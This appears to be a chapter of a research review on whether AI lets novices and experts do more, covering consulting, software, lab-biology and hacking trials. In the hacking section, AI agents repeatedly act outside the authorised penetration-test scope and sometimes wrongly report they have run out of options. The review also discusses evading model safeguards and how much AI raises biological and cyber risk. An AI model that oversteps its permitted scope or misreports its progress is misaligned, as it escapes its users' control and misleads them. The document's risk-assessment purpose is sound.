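For the argument about small actors, it matters even more whether AI lets people do work they were never trained to do. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested this at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, in spring 2024. They gave data science problems to consultants, more than 60% of whom had never written code or knew only the basics.

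Half of the consultants could use ChatGPT with GPT-4 and had training in asking it technical questions. The others had training in using Google and programmers' question-and-answer websites. Each consultant did two of three 90-minute tasks: cleaning and combining data with code, finding errors in statistical work, and building a model to predict football results. The researchers had chosen problems that ChatGPT got wrong on its own. For comparison, 44 of BCG's own data scientists did the tasks without AI.

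| Task | Consultants without AI | Consultants with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 points below the data scientists | 14 points below |
| Statistics | 32 points below | 12 points below |
| Prediction | 43 points below | 26 points below |

AI closed most of the gap in coding and statistics, and the remaining gap in coding was small enough to be due to chance. Only five people completed the whole coding task correctly, all of them with AI. In the more open-ended prediction task, where people had to choose their own approach, AI closed less than half of the gap.

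The consultants also contributed something, since ChatGPT alone would have failed. On the multiple-choice biology test described earlier, by contrast, novices with AI scored no higher than the models did alone. The consultants may have done better because they were used to analytical work, or because the researchers had designed the tasks to need a person.

The consultants did not keep their new ability without the AI. When both groups later answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, those who had used it before did no better than those who had not. The researchers compare AI to an exoskeleton, which makes its wearer stronger only while it is on. But the consultants had used ChatGPT for only a few hours, so the trial can't show what they would learn from months of practice.

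A person who depends on a company's model for misuse loses the ability if the company closes their account. Running an open-weight model avoids that risk, and the user never has to learn the skill as long as the model is good enough.

People also became worse at judging the AI after seeing it succeed at things they could not check well themselves. After the tasks, the researchers asked how likely GPT-4 was to answer various questions correctly. On the four it could not answer, those who had just used it were 5 to 10 percentage points more confident in it than the others.

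The trial has weaknesses. Only 487 of the 986 consultants finished both tasks, although similar numbers dropped out of each group. OpenAI helped design the tasks, and one of its employees co-wrote the paper.

An earlier BCG experiment tested consultants on work they already knew how to do. *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a study of the value that AI both created and destroyed. Consultants worked faster and more accurately with AI on tasks the model could handle, but on a task beyond its abilities they did worse than people without it. The benefit of AI therefore depends on whether users can tell which kind of task they have, and the later trial suggests that a day of using AI does not teach them to do this.

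### Experienced programmers

The best-known case of AI making people slower is METR's 2025 trial, which followed 16 experienced developers through 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. The developers picked the tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. METR estimated that AI slowed them by 19%, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, and the developers misjudged the effect by about 40 percentage points. The trial tested early-2025 tools on people who had little need for outside knowledge, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

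METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. The estimated time saving of 18% mentioned earlier applies to the returning developers. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4%, with a range from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex and doing other work while they waited, which made their working time hard to record. Developers' reluctance to work without AI also made the results unreliable, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to that reluctance. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI.

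The effect of AI also varied by task and by developer. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. The highest estimate among 57 developers tends to overstate the true gain, because it is partly due to luck.

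In November 2026, METR tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which people had eight hours to make an AI training program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. This is a large difference between two models released within the same year, but it can't be combined with the earlier results because the pilot had no group without AI.

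### Why people report larger gains

People who use AI at work report much larger gains than these trials found. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders. The typical respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. Asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents typically answered between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

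The two answers differ partly because AI changes which tasks people do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week. The time saved looks large, but the researcher would probably never have spent a week on the display, and the project may hardly benefit from it.

METR (2026) shows how a large time saving on single tasks can mean a modest gain overall. One estimate from chatbot transcripts is that AI cuts the time for a task by 80%, which makes the work five times as fast. If the affected tasks have a weight of 11%, a standard economic approximation implies that output rises by 0.11 × ln 5, or about 17%. METR thinks even this is probably too high, because the requests people bring to a chatbot are not typical of all the work in those categories.

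There are other reasons to doubt the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold in two or more answers. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value.

### More code, but not more software

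Thomas Kwa argued that faster coding helps less if the rest of a project can't keep up. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this with records from 718 companies up to March 2026. They compared companies that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Because this was not a randomised trial, they had to assume that the companies would otherwise have changed in similar ways.

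After companies adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in the number of finished tasks or projects, and their estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also found no sign that the tasks had become larger. Reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

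Suppose a company's reviewers can check 100 changes a week, and agents raise the number submitted from 100 to 123. The company still finishes 100, or fewer if the new changes need more correction. It would benefit more from faster or better checking than from more code.

Some individuals nevertheless produce a great deal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined work by 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Epoch AI used three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each change without AI. By this estimate, a contributor did more than 24 hours of work, the equivalent of three eight-hour shifts, on 2% of working days in spring 2025 and 8% a year later. On about three-quarters of days the total was still under 12 hours.

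Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The highest of the three models' estimates for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest. The engineers also work with colleagues at a company that makes AI, so most people working alone may not be able to match their best days.

Research at AI companies may be speeding up more than ordinary software work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed from the published version most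 of the evidence METR had found most informative. The speedup estimate is for a whole company with many researchers and a lot of computing power, so it can't be converted into a gain per person.

Checking still matters because models can't yet be trusted to finish a job properly by themselves. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six current models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

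### Which tasks and people gain most

The largest measured gains came on short, well-specified tasks that needed a skill the person lacked, like the coding task at BCG. Gains were smaller on the open-ended prediction task. They were smallest, and at first negative, for programmers working on code they knew well. AI also helped with drafting and coming up with ideas, but not with choosing between the ideas.

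Beginners may not always gain the most from AI. At Procter & Gamble, people who regularly developed products gained 0.43 from AI when working alone, compared with 0.32 for those who didn't, although the difference could be due to chance. On BCG's prediction task, consultants who could already code gained 27 points, well above the average. With AI, they also came within 5 points of the data scientists on the other two tasks. AI can help a beginner a great deal with a task that someone else has defined, but people with some knowledge of the field are better placed to decide what to do and whether the result is right.

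Difficulty spotting mistakes limits what someone can do alone with AI in an unfamiliar field. Code often fails visibly, and its author can run it again, but a flawed statistical analysis may look fine to someone who has never done statistics. If the only reliable test is to use the result, a beginner may not discover a mistake until the whole project fails.

### One-person companies

Someone who runs a company alone resembles a small actor more closely than an employee who does a colleague's job for a day does, because they have to choose the product, build it, sell it and deal with whatever goes wrong, for months or years. None of the trials above followed anyone doing this. In METR's survey, people at startups reported larger gains than others did, but they were judging their own work, and most startups have more than one person.

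A rise in the number of one-person companies would be weak evidence by itself. People also start companies because they lost a job, and an owner without employees can still pay contractors. Comparing the sales and survival of these companies with those of similar ones from before AI agents would be more informative, if the comparison included companies that failed.

Chen and Stratton's findings could apply to these companies in two ways. An owner with no colleagues doesn't have to wait for a review and can release code as soon as an agent finishes it, so a one-person company might turn extra code into extra software more easily than a large firm can. But errors that reviewers would have caught then reach customers, and the owner has to find time to fix them.

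## Biology experiments with beginners

None of the workplace trials required hands-on work, but making a biological weapon would. Biology matters most to the argument about lone attackers because a disease can spread by itself. In February 2026, two research groups published tests of whether AI helps beginners with biology. Both groups used leading models from mid-2025, but their headline results seem to contradict each other.

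*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices working in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues, cited earlier, gave novices hard biology problems to solve at a computer and found that AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16.

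Older studies are mainly of historical interest. In 2024, OpenAI and RAND each tested people on written tasks, such as planning and finding information, using models that are long out of date. The few earlier studies of hands-on work were brief, had no more than ten participants, or both.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological subjects, so they were not typical members of the public. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI, and the models ran without the filters that normally catch dangerous biology requests.

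Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. Participants had to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from decided whether it passed.

Together, the five tasks used a harmless virus to model how a virus is made from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core series of steps. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

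| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

AI made the most visible difference in cell culture (growing cells). Success rates were 13.5 percentage points higher with AI, a gap that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a statistically significant difference. AI users also succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. This was one of several comparisons, so some caution is sensible, but AI users did better on success, time and attempts.

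The low rates for the full sequence surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but laboratory experience evidently didn't make it easier to predict how beginners would do.

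### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no effect"

A difference is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one as large. If a trial finds no significant difference, AI may have had no effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect its effect.

Low completion rates made the trial much less sensitive than its designers had intended. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants assuming that about 19% would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. Only nine of the 153 participants completed them. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have been ahead.

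Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The researchers had aimed for 90% power. With the completion rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance of detecting the effect would have been 73%.

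The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32. Since 6.6% of people succeeded without AI, that would mean about two more successes per hundred beginners.

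The researchers chose this method after the trial produced few successes, so it provides weaker evidence than the comparison they planned in advance. It still suggests that a fivefold gain from mid-2025 models is very unlikely for people like the participants, while a modest gain is quite possible.

Partial progress also favoured the AI group. The researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed every step except the last one in assembling DNA. These results overlap, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A model of how far each person got accounted for this and gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. Modest help at every stage could add up over a long project, as the earlier four-stage example showed, but it did not lead more people to finish within the eight weeks.

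The nine who finished were probably unusual. People had to succeed at cell culture before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production had finished the core tasks. If success at those two tasks were independent, the rates in the table imply that only 2% to 3% of each group would have managed both. Between 5% and 7% did, which suggests that the same people tended to succeed at everything, though part of the overlap may reflect who kept attending. Even so, an average over 153 volunteers may reveal little about how much AI helps the most able and persistent beginners, and a threat from small actors would come from people like them.

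### Problems on a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested two groups of novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long coding or design task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

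Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of problems. The overall odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices averaged 0.05 out of 1 with the internet and 0.28 with AI, while experts without AI averaged 0.22. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

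Unaided novices scored lowest on those tests, and models alone usually did at least as well as novices with AI. On a general set of laboratory questions, for example, models alone scored 0.61 and novices with AI scored 0.42.

Novices with AI did no better than those without it on one long design problem, scoring 0.53 against 0.58. The researchers had given every participant the paper the problem was based on. They suspect this removed much of AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for the key source. If so, part of the uplift on other tests came from finding the right information quickly. Participants also received incomplete instructions for this problem by mistake, so the result is less reliable than the others.

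The study has other weaknesses besides the short time experts had for each question. The written tests rely on just ten people, some participants had tested AI models before, and a few found some of the questions online.

Zhang and colleagues also found that in 89.6% of cases, participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. That figure is worrying, but it comes from analysing what participants wrote about their work, and those who met an occasional refusal may not have mentioned it.

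### Comparing the two results

1.42 and 4.16 aren't directly comparable, because the first is a ratio of success rates and the second is a ratio of odds. Converted to a ratio of success rates, using the novices' 5% accuracy without AI as the baseline, the computer study's interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.3.

The upper end of the laboratory trial's interval, 2.62, falls inside that range, so the studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. AI probably still helped more at the computer than in the laboratory.

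The most obvious reason is that a computer test only requires an answer, while laboratory work also requires someone to carry it out. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The comparison is slightly biased against AI because people divided their questions among several models. But Hong and colleagues plausibly suggest that watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description.

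Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar frustration and effort, so the AI users weren't simply having a worse time.

Laboratory work also takes longer, and later steps depend on earlier ones. An early mistake could set someone back by days and leave them unable to begin a later task, whereas a wrong answer to a test question loses only one mark. Some participants may have been on track to succeed when the eight weeks ended. The people in the computer study had hours for each problem and could attempt the next one even if they failed.

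### Getting the best out of a model

In both studies, people often failed to get information the models could have provided. This is clearest in the computer study, because Zhang and colleagues could compare novices with the models working alone. Most novices (83%) tried to verify the models' output, but those who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Novices will often be wrong when they overrule a model that is more accurate than they are.

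Users also seem to misjudge how AI helps them. When asked what was most useful, 35% of the novices chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and only 12% chose spotting errors. But the researchers' analysis suggested that correcting major errors did more to raise scores. The estimate of how much AI increased these corrections is imprecise, ranging from 6 to 67 percentage points.

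In the laboratory, participants averaged 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used AI at all. Two in five never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Among people with AI, neither heavier use nor more images predicted success at cell culture. Four hours of training may not have been enough for people to learn what to ask, or the models may not have been able to produce better answers.

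### When the advice was wrong

A later analysis suggests that the models' answers were a large part of the problem. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the AI group. It was a collaboration between RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The analysis focused on a planning step in the DNA task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method. They could do this entirely on a computer, where AI should be most useful.

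By their last attempt, only 29 people in the AI group had a plan that could have worked, and only 12 completed the task. The original analysis made it look as though most had failed at the lab work, because 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones. But many of those 56 had requested several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones.

The estimated success rate at the hands-on stage therefore rises from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad plans might have failed in the lab anyway. Those with workable plans may also have been more careful. 17 of the 29 still failed, so hands-on skill clearly mattered too.

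Wrong advice was an obstacle in the trial alongside poor manual skill, so a better chatbot could help beginners more. Developers can fix wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes. The mid-2025 models had also coped much less well with badly written prompts. Beginners write many of those, so a model that tolerates them could help more people even if their skill at using it doesn't improve.

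Deferring to the models helped novices on computer tests because the models were usually better than they were. But in the DNA task, people who trusted a wrong recommendation could spend days on a plan that had no chance of working. As with the BCG consultants, the benefit depends on knowing when to trust the model, and Hong and colleagues suspect that beginners often can't tell.

### How strong a barrier is tacit knowledge?

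Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggested that written knowledge is not enough to make a biological weapon. The laboratory trial partly supports that view, since most people failed even with AI. But the pattern across tasks suggests that practical skill is not always the main barrier.

More than half of the participants managed to culture cells without a mentor or AI. Experts had expected this to be hard for beginners because it depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Fewer than one in five succeeded at assembling DNA, which required more work on the computer. AI seemed to help more with cell culture than with DNA, the reverse of what one would expect if AI simply supplied knowledge but not manual skill. Repeated attempts and online videos can apparently replace some of what a mentor teaches.

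Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that people who work on biosecurity rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because some forms of misuse need only basic skills. These SecureBio scientists and their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience combined, but their claim is an informed judgement, not a measurement. SecureBio staff also worked on the computer study and on the reanalysis of the laboratory trial, so the three sources shouldn't count as fully independent support for the same view.

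*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) had already argued from examples that existing models could guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. In the laboratory trial, however, about 95% of participants did not complete a simplified sequence of tasks with a harmless virus, even though they had models without their usual filters, a supply of materials and 156 hours. But a motivated user might be much more persistent than a paid volunteer.

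Trained scientists also seem to gain less from AI in the laboratory than elsewhere. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found this pattern among researchers who use AI a great deal. These researchers already have practical skills, so beginners' lack of them can't be the whole reason AI helps less with experiments. Experiments also take time that AI can't always shorten, because it can't make cells grow faster.

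The trial's success rates do not measure the chance that a beginner could make a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. Active Site adds that the virus used in the trial is generally considered easier to produce than influenza. Someone making a dangerous virus in secret would have none of these advantages.

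Other conditions made success harder than it might be outside the study. Participants could not study the tasks between sessions, ask other people for help or continue after eight weeks, whereas a determined person could spend a year on the work. Nobody has measured whether that extra time would outweigh the lack of a ready-made laboratory.

### Trials with newer models

Companies began testing people on a much smaller scale before the laboratory trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven AI companies, of which only Anthropic had such a trial in July 2025. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used the internet alone, and others used a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

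According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's early trials showed notable uplift. The trials contributed to the company's decision to add stronger protections to Claude Opus 4, a step Anthropic describes as precautionary. But each group had so few people that one or two unusually good or bad plans could move the average a lot.

By April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, listed two trials with human participants, including one on writing a virology protocol. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on the card, gives the main results. Protocols by people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview running as an agent.

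This is a substantial improvement in planning, but if a single critical failure can ruin the work, a protocol with four is unusable unless someone finds and corrects them. The improvement doesn't show whether beginners could do that at the bench. By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

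The UK AI Security Institute reports larger effects than the 2025 trial found. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says the institute concluded that AI makes non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone does. The institute checked this in a real laboratory, so the result doesn't depend only on how the plans looked on paper. But the importance of the increase depends on how often non-experts succeed with the internet alone, and writing a feasible plan is only one part of the work.

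The institute also found in internal studies that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That alone doesn't show that AI improved their performance, because five people in the 2025 trial completed the core tasks without it. The institute's finding that models were significantly more helpful than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments may matter more. Amodei's reply to the argument from tacit knowledge depends on this ability.

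Newer models still have trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug and genetics laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence available at the time, and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

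When given a one-sentence hint, the agents often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. An expert can supply such a hint, but a novice may not know one is needed. The score also has limits, because Reilly and colleagues based the criteria on what the laboratory had decided, and another choice might sometimes have been reasonable.

The forecasters expected little change if the laboratory trial were repeated. Parry and colleagues report that, after seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters gave a median prediction for the AI group of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These figures may be too low, because the forecasters had overestimated AI the first time and may have overcorrected. They also answered before the reanalysis showed how many failures began with wrong advice that newer models no longer give.

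AI companies can release new models faster than large trials can test them. One of the laboratory trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. AI companies released four new frontier models while the participants were at work. The co-author proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster computer tests. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap.

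The same co-author expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Researchers would have to recruit whole teams of scarce specialists and decide what counts as success in work that nobody has done before. Until they run such trials, the evidence from real laboratories will mostly concern how much AI helps beginners, with little about how much more it could enable trained specialists to do.

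## Hacking experiments with people of different skill

Hacking is easier to study than laboratory biology. Researchers can give every participant an identical copy of a target and have results within a day, so their trials can include experts as well as beginners. All of the work also happens on a computer, so an AI agent can carry out the steps itself instead of only giving advice.

### How people test hacking skill legally

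Breaking into a system without permission is a crime, so these studies use targets built for the purpose or opened to testers. In a capture-the-flag competition, organisers build programs and websites with deliberate flaws and hide a short piece of text, the flag, behind each flaw. Teams score points by submitting flags. Results are easy to check, but competitors know that every target has a flaw, and usually nobody is defending the target.

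In a penetration test, the owner of a system authorises people to try to break in. The owner limits what they may touch (the scope) and receives a report of the weaknesses they find. Testers have to decide where to look and when to give up, much as a real attacker would. Scoring takes more work, because experts have to check which reported weaknesses are real and how serious they are.

### Experienced testers with and without AI

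*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) reports a controlled penetration test with 40 people. The researchers paired participants by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack their own copy of a simulated company network, most of which was closed off from outside. The researchers also ran the agent once on its own. Experts gave each confirmed weakness 1 to 8 points for severity.

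| Result | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of confirmed weaknesses | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found weaknesses in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |
| Total actions outside the scope | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. On average, AI multiplied the score by about 2.5 and cost roughly $8 per person.

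The agent scored 76 by itself, so the synergy ratio described earlier is about 0.87, and by score alone the people contributed nothing. But 13 of the 20 people working with the agent got into the internal network, which the agent failed to do in its one run alone. That run is weak evidence that the agent couldn't get in by itself, since an agent that succeeds half the time would have a 50% chance of failing in a single run.

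The records of what participants did make it more believable that they contributed to the results. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions, of which about half told the agent what to do next and a fifth restricted or stopped it. When working alone, the agent kept working on one application on the outer machines and found many weaknesses but no way further in. A participant whose agent had stalled on the same application moved the agent to a different one and got inside. Another participant's agent reported that it had run out of options, but it found a way in after the participant told it to keep looking. A third participant accepted a similar report and stopped.

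The highest individual score, 158, went to a tester working without AI, while the best score with AI was 135. People without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody using AI found, 11 of them in the two most serious categories. Using the same model seems to have narrowed the search, since 12 of the 13 people who got inside with AI used the same entry point.

Experts rejected about 26% of the weaknesses reported by people with AI, compared with about 19% for those without it. The AI group also reported three times as many, so the experts had far more to check. Most of the actions outside the scope came from four people, but the problem was common among the others too. A criminal wouldn't need to stay within a scope, though an agent that attacks machines its user didn't choose might attract attention.

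Nearly everyone in the study was an experienced tester. Each group had only one person at the lowest of four experience levels, so the results provide little evidence about beginners.

### Whether beginners or experts gain more

AI that explains things has mostly helped less experienced people, while people who already know the field seem to benefit more from directing agents through long tasks. The evidence for both claims is weaker than it should be.

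*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to run with 157 people below expert level. Half of them had access to leading AI models from 2025. Participants worked on three chains of tasks, each representing a complete attack. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with technical backgrounds. The effects on completion were generally not statistically significant.

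As with the laboratory trial, the lack of significance doesn't rule out a useful effect. If the two skill groups were about equal in size, each comparison had around 40 people per side, so the margin of error was roughly 20 points. The gap between 18 and 5 therefore only weakly suggests that novices gain more.

The novices' gain was largest on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave people enough basic skill, or enough motivation, to continue. Refusals also hindered the AI users. Half of them met at least one, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-up messages.

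*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code. In the study, 24 experts and 24 novices analysed two programs, one with AI and one without. AI roughly doubled how much the novices understood per minute, bringing them level with the experts. The experts gained little, and false claims about security flaws sometimes misled them. But the novices averaged two years of experience, so they were not beginners in the sense used here, and the models dated from 2024.

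Competition results suggest that AI helps experts most. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* adds that some weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower because their agents got stuck in loops. However, teams chose whether to use AI, so those that did may have differed in other ways.

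*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour competition with 17 new challenges. All had access to an AI assistant, so the study can't measure how much access improved their results. Among people who knew little about hacking but had experience with AI, 64% reached middling or high scores. Among those with neither hacking knowledge nor AI experience, 85% solved one challenge or none.

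The researchers measured AI experience by asking how many security challenges people had already solved with AI. Anyone with a high number had also practised hacking, so the measure mixes the two skills. The results therefore don't show that skill with AI can replace skill at hacking.

Most participants had expected to work through problems with the assistant, but the chat records show that handing over a whole challenge was the most common approach. Participants almost never rejected a suggested command, and they typically ran it and reported the result within 23 seconds. Tang and colleagues found that skilled users did better by telling the model what they suspected and giving it details it could not see. Weaker teams often asked for the same solution again and again. One participant instead kept asking for explanations, solved several challenges and came second among the complete beginners.

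The other study of competition teams, *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026), compared ways of using AI. The teams had up to three people and came from North America, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. Some directed the AI step by step, some let agents work alone, and some combined the two. Teams that used agents, with or without step-by-step direction, completed more of the challenges that required repeated testing. This study had no group without AI either. Teams chose their own approach, and the organisers gave bonus points for autonomous agents, so more capable teams may simply have been more likely to build them.

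*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is the only study to follow a newcomer closely, and it has one participant. She is a computer science student and one of the paper's two authors, and she had no experience of hacking competitions. She used an AI agent over almost a year and solved four of five challenges from an Austrian national competition. For comparison, Schachner and Wachter surveyed 29 people who had tried the same competition. The student had about six years of work experience with computer systems and practised on other challenges first. Her result shows that a technically trained newcomer can solve such challenges with AI, but nobody knows how many she would have solved without it.

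### When the model works alone

The RAND trial was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved every one in under an hour, including those that almost none of the human participants had solved, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave simple instructions that required no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone able to install the tool could now do the same, which is plausible, but they did not test it with novices.

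Newer models have also caught up with experts on the reverse engineering tasks. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the two programs from the earlier study. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 understood the programs about as well as the ten best human participants and worked four to seven times as fast. Kimi K3 is open-weight, but running it takes far more computing power than most individuals own.

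Results also depended on how the researchers set up the test. Gemma 4, a model small enough to run on one graphics processor, scored 3.2 out of 7 on one program when it had to request the code piece by piece, and 6.8 when Doria and colleagues gave it a readable version of the whole program at the start. A low score may therefore be due more to a poor setup than to a weak model.

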